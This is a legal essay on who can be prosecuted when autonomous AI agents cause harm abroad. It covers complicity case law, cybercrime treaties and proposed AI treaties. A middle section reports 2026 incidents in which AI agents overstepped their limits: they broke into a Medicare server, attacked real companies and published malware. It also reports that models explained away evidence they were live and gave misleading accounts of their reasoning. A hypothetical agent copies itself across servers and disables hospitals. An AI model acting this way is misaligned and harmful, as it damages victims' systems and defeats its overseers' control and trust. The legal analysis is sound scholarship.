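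In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians accused oil companies of helping the Nigerian government attack protesters. The US Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute is presumed not to cover conduct abroad. To overcome that presumption, a claim must "touch and concern" the United States strongly enough, and having an office there was not sufficient.

In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), the Court ruled five to four that the statute does not allow suits against foreign corporations. Victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories had alleged that a Jordanian bank moved money for terrorist groups, partly through its New York branch. The majority worried that such suits would cause friction with other governments, and Jordan had protested this one.

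American companies could still be sued in principle, but *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021) made such suits much harder to bring. Six Malians said that traffickers had taken them as children to work on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, and that Nestlé USA and Cargill had supported the farms with money, tools and training. The Court held that general business decisions made at an American headquarters did not connect the case closely enough to the United States.

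*Cisco Systems v. Doe* seemed to avoid that problem. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued in 2011 over the Golden Shield, a Chinese censorship and surveillance network. They alleged that Cisco had designed technology for it in California, and that police used this technology to find believers and then tortured them. Cisco's products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web, according to a 2008 company presentation described in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026). Cisco denied the allegations. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case continue and held that a helper must know it is assisting a crime but need not have that purpose.

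The Supreme Court ended the suit on 23 June 2026. It held six to three that judges may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, as FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* explains. In 2004 the Court had suggested that the statute might allow a small class of modern human rights claims, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett now wrote that "this class is a null set." The Court also held, eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act, a 1991 law that lets victims sue torturers, does not cover people who aid and abet them.

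Because the Court decided only that judges could not create such a claim, it did not rule on what Cisco had known or choose between the knowledge and purpose tests. The Ninth Circuit's analysis no longer supports any lawsuit, but nobody has shown that the court misread international law. The ruling appears to leave room for lawsuits over the few wrongs that Congress had in mind in 1789, including piracy.

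In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), David Scheffer argues that the decision makes it harder to hold American companies liable for complicity abroad. Scheffer is a former US war crimes ambassador who had supported the plaintiffs in a brief. He is right about civil suits, which had put most of the pressure on companies. Export controls and criminal law still apply, and Congress could pass a statute that lets victims sue accomplices. But federal prosecutors have rarely used the law against torture committed abroad, and they show little sign of wanting to use it against American companies.

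Some victims have sued without relying on the Alien Tort Statute. In October 2025 a New York jury ordered the French bank BNP Paribas to pay more than $20 million to three Sudanese refugees, after finding that its services had helped sustain the government of Omar al-Bashir. Their claims rested on Swiss law because the bank had done much of the business through Geneva. The bank said it would appeal.

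American law also expressly lets victims of certain terrorist attacks sue those who knowingly gave substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man whom ISIS killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under that law because ISIS had used their services to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. They knew that ISIS was on their platforms but had treated it like any of their billion other users, and the family could not connect the companies' help to the attack.

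## Whom existing law could reach behind an autonomous AI

The complicity cases all involved suppliers and financiers of human criminals. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into real computer systems that nobody had meant them to attack. Finding a state with jurisdiction over these incidents was fairly easy, but it was much harder to say whether any human had committed a crime.

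### The break-ins of 2026

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending got into a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told the government that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, but that there was no evidence it had reached patients' records.

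OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency noticed the message.

Australia could claim jurisdiction on ordinary grounds because the agent had entered an Australian government system, and the United States could because OpenAI is an American company. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November his government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations, including one to consider reforming the criminal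 law, and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

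The main obstacle to prosecution is probably proving intention. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, points to two offences in the country's Criminal Code that could apply to AI break-ins, unauthorised changes to data and unauthorised access to restricted data. Both require prosecutors to prove that a person intended to cause the change or access, which is difficult when a model acts on its own. OpenAI's staff had asked for research. If none of them foresaw that the agent would break into a server to do it, Australia has jurisdiction over the company but perhaps no offence to charge. The slow response in August and September doesn't provide one, because the agent had taken the data in June and OpenAI found no sign of continuing access. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", but that argument may work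 under the present law.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three more break-ins by the company's Claude models. Each test required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company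 as real. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

The United States again had a link through the company's nationality, and every country with a victim had one through territory. Those countries may not have known it, since two of the victims hadn't noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic's July report named neither the victims nor their countries. A foreign prosecutor would also need Anthropic's records of what the models did. The company agreed to show them to METR, an independent evaluation group, but the prosecutor would probably have to request them through the American authorities.

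The European Commission has treated the incidents as a regulatory matter. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disputed whether the EU's AI Act covered the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Act allows fines for negligence, so the Commission would not have to show that anyone at either company intended a break-in.

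Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it a connection. The operator in this case was a government body, and Anthropic was the supplier. If another country wanted to prosecute the testers, they could try to claim functional immunity, but Anthropic's own engineers could not.

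In July Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational mistakes, but by September it had concluded that the models were also partly at fault. It found "biased reasoning", meaning that the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if this could do harm. In criminal law, recklessness means that a person consciously took an unjustified risk, so a finding that a model was reckless does not prove that an engineer was.

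The findings could still matter in a later case. When Anthropic recreated a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. An operator who knew those figures and ran such a model without checking its internet connection would struggle to deny being aware of the risk.

### Trying the universal crimes on a harder case

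None of the Claude models in the July report copied itself out of Anthropic's control, and the Medicare breach did little direct damage. In a hypothetical worse case, an operator in one country sets up an AI agent, which copies itself to rented servers in three other countries. The operator pays the three hosts through a payments company, which is the enabler. The agent then disables hospital computers in a fifth country, and patients die.

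This isn't piracy, even if the operator wanted a ransom and so acted for private ends, because the hospitals and servers are all on some state's territory.

A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, so if the five countries are at peace, killing hospital patients is some other crime. It could be a war crime if the fifth country were at war and the operator were working for its enemy. The laws of war give hospitals special protection, although lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage counts as an "attack".

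In wartime, a prosecutor might not have to prove that the operator wanted civilians to suffer. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. Coco gives the example of a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but uses it in a city anyway and destroys a school. The general could be guilty under the tribunal's test. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which would be harder to prove. Negligence alone would not be enough under either test.

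Crimes against humanity come closest to fitting the example, and they don't require a war. The Rome Statute defines them as murder and other listed acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and the attack need not be military. Disabling hospitals across a country could well count as widespread.

The policy element is the most likely to fail, because under Article 7 of the Rome Statute the attack must carry out the policy of a state or an organisation. A terrorist group that released the agent to kill patients would have such a policy, but a lone operator would not. A company would have one only if it meant to attack civilians, not if it only meant to make money from a dangerous system. Ignoring warnings is unlikely to be enough either. Under the court's official guide to the elements of crimes, an organisation can pursue a policy by deliberately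 doing nothing, but only in exceptional circumstances and only if it consciously aims to encourage the attack.

National courts may be freer to prosecute crimes against humanity, because the Yugoslavia tribunal held in *Kunarac* (2002) that customary law does not require the attack to be part of a policy. A court that followed this ruling could convict a lone operator, but only if it found that the operator knew of an attack directed against civilians. It could not convict someone who merely lost control of the system.

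Torture usually requires the involvement of a public official, so the charge would fail if everyone behind the agent were a private person. The Rome Statute has a version that requires no official, but the victims must be in the custody or under the control of the accused. Both definitions also require that someone intend to inflict severe pain or suffering, so a government that ran the agent carelessly wouldn't be guilty of torture.

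The existing universal crimes cover a person who uses an AI agent as a weapon in a war or in an organised attack on civilians. Any state could try that person, just as it could if the weapon had been a bomb. These crimes do not cover most other operators of AI agents.

### Ordinary jurisdiction and the cybercrime conventions

All five countries in the example have an ordinary claim to jurisdiction, based on the harm to the hospitals, the operator's conduct or the servers that the agent ran on. Two treaties support these claims. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 has about eighty members, including the United States and Australia but not Russia or China. The UN General Assembly adopted a second cybercrime convention in December 2024, which takes effect once forty states have ratified it. Both require members to outlaw breaking into computers, damaging data and seriously hindering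 the working of a computer system. Disabling a hospital's computers clearly falls under the last offence.

Article 22 of the Budapest Convention requires each member to give its courts jurisdiction over offences on its territory and aboard its ships and aircraft. Members must also cover offences their nationals commit abroad if the act is a crime where it took place, although they may opt out of this rule. According to the convention's explanatory report, a state has territorial jurisdiction when the computer under attack is on its soil, even if the attacker is elsewhere. Article 22 of the UN convention also requires territorial jurisdiction, and it allows members to add jurisdiction over crimes by their nationals, against their nationals or against the state itself.

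The treaties do less if the operator moves to a sixth country that the agent never touched and that country refuses to extradite. The Budapest Convention requires the country to be able to try the operator only if it refused because the operator is its own citizen. The UN convention lets members take jurisdiction over any suspect on their territory whom they don't extradite, but this is optional, so a sixth country that never used the option could shelter the operator without breaking the treaty.

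A country that did use it could try a foreigner for disabling foreign hospitals from abroad. This looks very much like universal jurisdiction, but in Kontorovich's view the members have only delegated their own jurisdiction to one another, so if neither the operator's country nor the hospitals' country had joined, both could object to the trial.

Both conventions apply only to intentional conduct, and this limits them far more than their rules on jurisdiction do. The Budapest Convention leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. Swedish courts, which can treat indifference to a result as intent, could therefore convict operators whom courts with a narrower definition of intent would acquit.

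### The operator

An operator who sets an AI agent to attack hospitals commits the crime personally. Some scholars would say that the operator acts through the agent, like someone who sends a bomb with an unwitting courier. Coco objects that a courier is a person and an AI system is an instrument, so the operator is better described as a direct perpetrator. Coco accepts that the label makes little difference, since the operator is guilty as a perpetrator either way. The operator should not escape guilt because the agent chose which hospitals to attack. The hospitals' country could charge the operator with murder as well as cybercrime.

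Now suppose the operator only told the agent to earn money online. The hospitals' government emails the operator proof of what the agent is doing, and the operator reads it but keeps paying for the servers because the agent is profitable. Under the Rome Statute, and in many national systems, people intend a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Many courts would therefore infer intent from the payments the operator makes after reading the email.

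If the servers were paid for in advance, the prosecution would have to rely on a failure to act. According to Coco, users can be guilty as perpetrators if they realise that an AI system is causing unlawful harm, have a legal duty to stop it and deliberately do nothing. In many countries that duty falls on whoever created the danger. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had started the fire and then made no attempt to deal with it. An operator who started the agent is in much the same position. If the agent no longer obeys instructions, the operator can at least stop the payments and warn the hosts.

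For this argument to succeed, the prosecution would have to show which person read and understood the warning. A message can go unread, as OpenAI's did at Services Australia, and a large company may receive thousands of complaints about its systems, most of them mistaken.

An operator who carelessly never checked what the agent could reach commits no offence that either cybercrime convention requires states to create. International criminal law doesn't cover this operator either because, as Coco explains, it deliberately requires more than negligence. American law makes it an offence to recklessly damage a computer, but only for someone who intentionally gained access without authorisation. On Anthropic's account of its own incidents, the company and Irregular were careless in this sense. Neither knew about the open connection, and the people who told Claude to attack a fictional company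 did not intend it to enter a real one.

If patients die, many countries could also charge the operator with negligent homicide or a similar offence, but they would have to prove causation. In September 2020, ransomware disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but could not show that the delay had killed her. The attackers seem to have been targeting the university rather than its hospital, and they handed over the decryption key when police told them so.

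Coco thinks prosecutors will often fail even against operators who knew a good deal, because they must show that the accused understood how the system was likely to behave, and nobody can fully explain how such systems reach their decisions. Cases will be strongest when the failure was predictable, for instance because someone moved a system from the setting it was trained for to one where it was bound to go wrong.

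Responsibility is also spread across many people, which Coco calls "the problem of many hands". In Anthropic's incidents, one company wrote the instructions and another supplied the environment. The engineer who wrote that there was no internet access may have had good reason to believe it. Charging the company doesn't fully solve this. Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, a company can be liable when poor supervision by its managers allowed an offence, but only if a human, rather than an AI agent, committed the offence under the company's authority and for its benefit.

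### Hosts and enablers: helping with a crime nobody committed

If the operator intended the harm, a host or enabler can be an ordinary accomplice. A host who wants the hospitals to fail and provides servers for that purpose would be guilty under any test for complicity. A host who doesn't care about the hospitals, but learns of the attack and keeps renting out the servers, would be guilty under the knowledge test from *Furundžija* but probably not under the Rome Statute's purpose test. The Budapest Convention is also narrow, since it requires states to punish only helpers who intend the offence to take place. The three hosts could therefore respond in the same way to the same warning and face different outcomes in their three countries.

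The case is harder if a careless operator has lost track of the agent but the host knows about the attack. Suppose the hospitals' government sends the host clear proof, and the host could shut its server down in minutes but keeps it running for the rent. The host has the most knowledge and control, yet it may not be an accomplice, because an accomplice is liable only if someone else commits a crime. The operator was only careless, which isn't a crime under the conventions, and the agent can't commit one. Coco reaches the same conclusion for international crimes when a fully autonomous system carries out the whole act, since the helper then has no crime to assist.

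Other forms of liability have the same problem. Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute covers contributions to a crime by a "group of persons", and an agent with a negligent operator is not such a group. The Yugoslavia tribunal developed a doctrine that makes members of a criminal plan liable for foreseeable crimes outside it. Some scholars hoped this would reach the people behind an unpredictable AI system, but Coco is unpersuaded because somebody must still commit the additional crime.

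One solution is to treat the host as the perpetrator. If the agent is a tool, a person who deliberately keeps it running to do harm is arguably using it, even if someone else switched it on. This reasoning works well against a host who wants the hospitals to fail, even if the operator is innocent, but less well against one who only wants the rent. The conventions define interference by acts such as entering, transmitting or deleting data, and leaving a server switched on is not obviously any of these. The rule in *Miller* may not apply either, because the host did not start the attack, though a court could find that renting out the server helped create the danger.

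Alternatively, national law may not require the direct author of a crime to have a guilty mind. In *R v Millward* (1994), an English employer sent a worker onto a main road with a tractor and a trailer whose hitch was badly maintained. The trailer came loose and killed someone. The jury acquitted the driver of causing death by reckless driving, but the Court of Appeal upheld the employer's conviction for procuring the offence. It was enough that the driver had done the forbidden act and the employer had the guilty mind.

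*Millward* is an encouraging precedent for prosecutors, but its driver was a person, capable of driving recklessly even though he had not. A court would have to go further and hold that software, too, can do the forbidden act. Some countries also reject the English rule. German law, for example, punishes a helper only if someone else intentionally committed the unlawful act.

A careless host that has received no warning and has not looked for illegal activity is safe from liability almost everywhere. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention states that service providers have no duty to monitor content in order to avoid liability for aiding an offence. EU law exempts a host from liability for what customers store on its servers, as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity. Once it knows, it must act quickly to keep the exemption. Losing the exemption doesn't by itself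 make the host guilty, because a prosecutor must still find an offence to charge it with.

An enabler is in much the same position as the host, but further removed from the attack. If the payments company moves money in order to keep a deliberate attack going, it is an accomplice. If it learns what a careless operator's agent is doing and keeps moving money, it benefits from the same gap as the host, and has a stronger argument than the host that it never used the agent. If it failed to check its customer, it may have broken anti-money-laundering rules, but those don't make it responsible for the harm to the hospitals.

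A developer that released the model's weights years earlier is even further removed from the crime. In Coco's reading of the case law, distance in time and place is no defence, so the developer could still be an accomplice. But it must have known that it was helping with a crime. Knowing that someone might misuse a model is surely too general to meet that test, or every publisher of open weights would be at risk of liability.

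Command responsibility looks like a better fit, because it punishes people for failing to prevent crimes. A military commander is guilty if subordinates commit international crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and took no reasonable steps to stop or punish. Civilian superiors have a little more protection under the Rome Statute, since they must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Some scholars have proposed treating an autonomous system as the subordinate.

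Coco gives good reasons to doubt this. Control over a weapon or an algorithm differs from authority over people, and the doctrine requires subordinates who commit crimes, which software can't do. It also requires effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent the harm, and a rogue AI is by definition outside anyone's control. The doctrine does apply to a commander whose human subordinates misuse an AI system. An executive whose staff knowingly kept the agent running could be liable on the same basis, but only if the attack on the hospitals was an international crime.

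### Why the AI is not a defendant

*Hostile acts without intent*, a Lowy Institute commentary on the Medicare breach, says the model acted "of its own volition". If that were literally true, the model might seem the obvious defendant. Some legal scholars have argued for punishing AI in what they call "hard AI crimes", where nobody can trace the harm to a person's wrongful act. This would also fill the gap in liability for hosts and enablers, since the AI's act would be a crime they could be charged with assisting.

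Most international lawyers reject the idea of holding an AI system itself criminally responsible. Coco argues that AI systems lack the awareness that criminal guilt requires, and that punishing them is meaningless because they can't suffer or feel guilt. Under the laws of war, even the most advanced autonomous weapon is only a means of fighting, and a UN group of government experts has advised that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use one.

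The argument from awareness is weaker than it looks, because courts convict companies, such as Lafarge for its payments to ISIS, and companies have no feelings either. But a company acts through people whose knowledge a court can examine, and a fine takes money from its owners and gives its managers a reason to behave better. An AI agent owns nothing unless the law lets it, and it has no owners or managers inside it to deter. A court could order someone to delete or retrain it, but a regulator can order that without a trial. Convicting the agent might also help the humans behind it avoid blame.

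Proving an AI's state of mind would also be difficult. The best evidence would be the model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic concluded that the model believed this, but in September it admitted that what the model wrote did not justify such strong claims. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Tests of the model's internal workings weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic built the model and had full access to it but could not establish what it believed, and a jury would have less evidence.

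Calling the agent an enemy of all mankind would change very little in law. It would not create a crime or supply the guilty mind missing from a case against a careless operator or an accomplice. It also would not let one country wipe servers in another, since even a navy chasing pirates needs consent to enter another state's territory. The state where a server is located can already order the host to switch it off, if its own law allows.

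Piracy law offers one precedent for proceeding against a thing instead of a person. In 1840 the captain of an American ship, the *Malek Adhel*, attacked several other vessels without the knowledge of the ship's owners. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1844 that the ship was forfeit even though the owners were innocent, because the law treated the ship itself as the offender. The owners kept the cargo. A court could similarly order the forfeiture of servers or model weights without deciding whether an AI can be guilty or whether its operator was careless. But a forfeiture order applies only where the court has authority, and the agent in the example has copies in three countries.

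## Whether a new universal offence for rogue AI could be made

Under present law, a careless operator whose AI agent breaks into foreign computers may not have committed a crime. The same is true of a company that keeps hosting the agent for payment. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. But a new American offence would not entitle other countries to try anyone, and they could object if American courts used it against foreigners with no link to the United States. For courts in any country to be able to try the people behind a rogue AI, governments would first have to agree on what the crime is and who may try it.

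### How a universal crime comes about

A new universal offence could develop through customary international law. Under conclusions the International Law Commission adopted in 2018, the practice behind a customary rule must be widespread, representative and consistent, but there is no minimum period. Many countries would have to outlaw the conduct, some would have to try foreigners for committing it abroad, and other governments would have to accept their right to do so. A state that objects persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it, so the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, could probably stay outside the rule.

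Prosecutions are rare even for atrocities, so there is little practice of this kind, and an AI offence would start with almost none. Governments were still debating the scope of universal jurisdiction in October 2026, when a Red Cross legal adviser delivered the ICRC's *Statement on universal jurisdiction to the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee* (2026).

A treaty is quicker and more exact than custom. Its members define the crime, write it into their own criminal codes and promise to extradite or prosecute any suspect they find. The treaty doesn't bind other states unless its rules become custom, but the UN Security Council can sometimes impose similar rules on them sooner. A 1999 treaty against financing terrorism had few members on 11 September 2001, but 17 days later the Council ordered every UN member to make such financing a crime. The United States and China can each veto such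 an order, so the Council could issue one for AI only if both accepted it.

Neither custom nor a treaty can make past conduct criminal. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids convicting people of something that was not a crime under national or international law when they did it. It makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law that nations recognise, but carelessness with software is not plausibly one of them. Custom also has no clear starting date, because no one declares when scattered laws and trials have become a rule, so an early defendant can argue that the rule had not yet formed when they acted.

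States may, however, give courts new power over an old crime. Britain's War Crimes Act of 1991 let British courts try people for killings in German-held territory during the Second World War if they had since settled in Britain. Murder was already a crime when the killings took place. In 1999 a jury convicted Anthony Sawoniuk, a retired railway worker, of murdering Jews in what is now Belarus in 1942.

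By the same reasoning, a treaty of the 2030s could let more countries try someone who deliberately used an agent to disable hospital computers in 2026. It could not make criminals of engineers whose agents broke into systems without being told to, unless the engineers had broken a law in force at the time. Countries that joined the treaty would not normally have to prosecute acts from before it took effect for them. In the Habré case, the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had a duty to prosecute only torture committed after the torture convention took effect for Senegal in June 1987, although it was free to prosecute earlier acts.

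### The crimes against humanity talks

The UN is now negotiating a convention on crimes against humanity. *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) traces it to a project that academics and other experts began in 2008. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2014 and produced a draft of 15 articles in 2019. The process then stalled for five years, until the General Assembly agreed in December 2024 to open formal negotiations.

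A preparatory committee for the crimes against humanity convention met in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026, according to the United Nations. REDRESS's *A Promising Start* reports that governments discussed the convention's scope, the definitions of the crimes and the duties of states. Governments had until 30 April to propose changes. Lord, McInnes and colleagues count 64 proposed amendments in *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (2026). In October more than 80 states spoke in the General Assembly's legal committee, some on behalf of groups.

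The preparatory committee will meet again for four days in April 2027 to prepare the text for negotiation. The conference itself will last three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029 (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session*). If the delegates finish on time, the treaty will have taken 21 years, and states will still have to ratify it. Its supporters also worry about what it will contain. Sadat and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Hope – and Vigilance – on the Road to a Crimes Against Humanity Treaty*, warn that supporters must redouble their efforts if they want a strong convention.

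The Commission's draft would be a good template for an AI offence. Article 6 requires member states to outlaw the crime itself and also attempting, ordering or assisting it. Articles 7 and 10 contain much the same duty to extradite or prosecute as the torture convention.

An AI treaty would probably be harder to agree on than one on crimes against humanity, which have had a detailed definition since 1998 and which no government defends. But countries negotiated the UN cybercrime convention faster. The General Assembly decided to start work on it in December 2019 and adopted the text in December 2024. At that pace, talks that opened in 2027 would produce a text in 2032.

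Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes an October proposal for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold sees broad political support for controls, citing the 163 countries that voted for a UN resolution that month. But the lack of a treaty after twelve years of talks suggests that broad support is not enough to produce one.

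### Whether rogue AI fits the reasons for universal jurisdiction

A treaty can give its members jurisdiction over one another's nationals for almost any crime. The usual reasons for universal jurisdiction matter more for persuading governments to sign and for claiming jurisdiction over the nationals of states that refuse.

Heinousness is a good reason to let any country try someone who releases an AI system to kill people, but a poor reason to let it try a careless operator, even after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. India had jurisdiction because the leak happened there, and in 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former officials of the company's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence. Warren Anderson, the American parent company's chief executive, had returned home in 1984, and the United States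 declined to extradite him. Few people argued that any country could therefore try him, and catastrophic carelessness with software doesn't seem different in kind.

The argument that piracy needs universal jurisdiction because it happens outside any state's territory doesn't apply to rogue AI. A pirate ship can be hundreds of miles from any state's territory, but an AI system always runs on hardware that some state controls. Putting the hardware at sea or in orbit makes little difference, because states have jurisdiction over the ships that fly their flag and the satellites they register.

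Kontorovich's practical version of this reason, that the high seas were expensive to police and easy to escape across, fits AI better. An agent might copy itself to a fourth country while investigators in the third are still applying for a court order. The fourth country already has the authority to switch the copy off, but it needs to find out quickly that the copy is there. Allowing more courts to try the case would not help with that.

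The argument that no state protects the offender applies better to lone programmers than to large companies, which pay taxes to their governments, supply their armed forces and help them compete with rivals. A company that runs its system with official approval resembles a state-licensed privateer more than a pirate.

Kontorovich would also require victims from many countries. That condition would exclude an agent that breaks into a single company's database, but not one that copies itself to every machine it can enter. A system that could kill everyone would threaten every state, so every state could invoke the protective principle, and universal jurisdiction would add little.

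The difficulty of proving a link to a state is a weak reason for universal jurisdiction over rogue AI, because the hard part is connecting the harm to a particular operator. *How to Count AIs* explains that AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, so it may be unclear which of them caused an injury. Ten operators might be running copies of the same model when one copy attacks a hospital. Universal jurisdiction would let more courts hear the case, but each would still need evidence of whose copy it was.

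The strongest objection to a universal offence is that territorial law covers most of these cases. Universal jurisdiction would matter mainly when the operator has moved to a country the agent never touched, or when the agent has not yet harmed anyone. Before any harm occurs, the main claims to jurisdiction belong to the operator's own state, the state where the operator acted and any state where the system runs. These may be the states least willing to prosecute.

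### What the existing proposals would punish

The most detailed treaty proposals aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

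Article IV bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Article VIII bans some research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Each member must prevent any person or company under its jurisdiction from doing this research. A separate clause bars members from assisting it, including by funding it, hosting it, or providing controlled chips. The commentary explains that the clause lists so many examples because a company in one country might hire somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, and each country should be responsible for its part.

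That clause covers much of what a host or enabler does, but it is addressed to governments, so a hosting company would commit a crime only if its own country made breaking the rule an offence. Article IX requires each member to pass the laws needed to penalise domestic researchers and organisations, and the commentary mentions the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That requirement would not by itself allow Japan to try a Canadian for research in Canada.

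A footnote to Article IX goes further, suggesting that members might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop [artificial superintelligence] at the expense of the people of Earth". This would change the nature of the crime, which now requires an attack on a civilian population. The current UN talks are an obvious place to raise the idea, though the deadline for written amendments has passed.

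Two features of the agreement would cause trouble in a criminal court. Article II treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. Governments can accept such a presumption about one another, but if a prosecutor used it to prove what a researcher intended, it would undermine the presumption of innocence. Article III lets the head of the technical body change the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days, so work that was legal one day could be a crime the next. The UN's 1971 drug convention handles a similar problem better, since a decision to add a substance to its lists takes full effect only 180 days after governments receive notice.

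*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same articles on assistance and penalties as Scher and colleagues' agreement, and the same note on crimes against humanity. Its writers offer it as an illustration and admit they are not well versed in international law. Its list of restricted research is vaguer. It includes all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or efficient. Governments could negotiate from that wording, but it is too broad to define a crime.

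Both texts would deny AI chips to countries that don't join. Article XII of the *Tentative Draft* also allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. As a last resort, these could include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and attacking AI hardware with military force. The article relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter mentions self-defence only in response to an armed attack, and most states reject force against a threat that is not imminent. Members of a treaty also can't sign away the rights of a country that never joined. Article XII treats the developer as an enemy to fight, as the older language of piracy treated pirates, and provides for no trial.

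Neither text would have made the break-ins of 2026 a crime, because both focus on how people build AI. An operator could comply with every limit on training and research and still lose control of a permitted system.

Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, looks to the International Criminal Court because a limit on AI development would mostly bind companies and researchers, whereas arms treaties bind states. Pearce recommends two of the court's features. The first is complementarity, under which the court acts only when national authorities are unable or unwilling to. The second is the duty of members under Part 9 of the Rome Statute to cooperate with investigations, which would matter if the data centre, the developers and the company were all in different countries.

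Pearce also worries about a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company develops a system unlawfully in one country and profits from it in another. A treaty could close much of this loophole without a criminal trial by keeping the product off members' markets. Pearce concedes that the court tries only human beings, that people may find illegal AI development much less heinous than genocide, and that governments are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over it. The court also usually needs states' consent, so a haven that refused to join would be nearly as safe as before.

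*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes making omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, a new crime with its own convention. It argues that omnicide is distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and that new technologies could soon let many governments and private groups bring about human extinction on their own. The law of genocide does leave a gap, because it requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and someone who wants to kill everybody may not care which group anyone belongs to.

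An offence of omnicide could only be used against attempts and preparation, because nobody would be left to hold a trial if the act succeeded. The difficult part would be defining which preparations count. The offence would also exclude nearly everyone who builds advanced AI, because they don't intend to destroy humanity, even if their critics expect them to.

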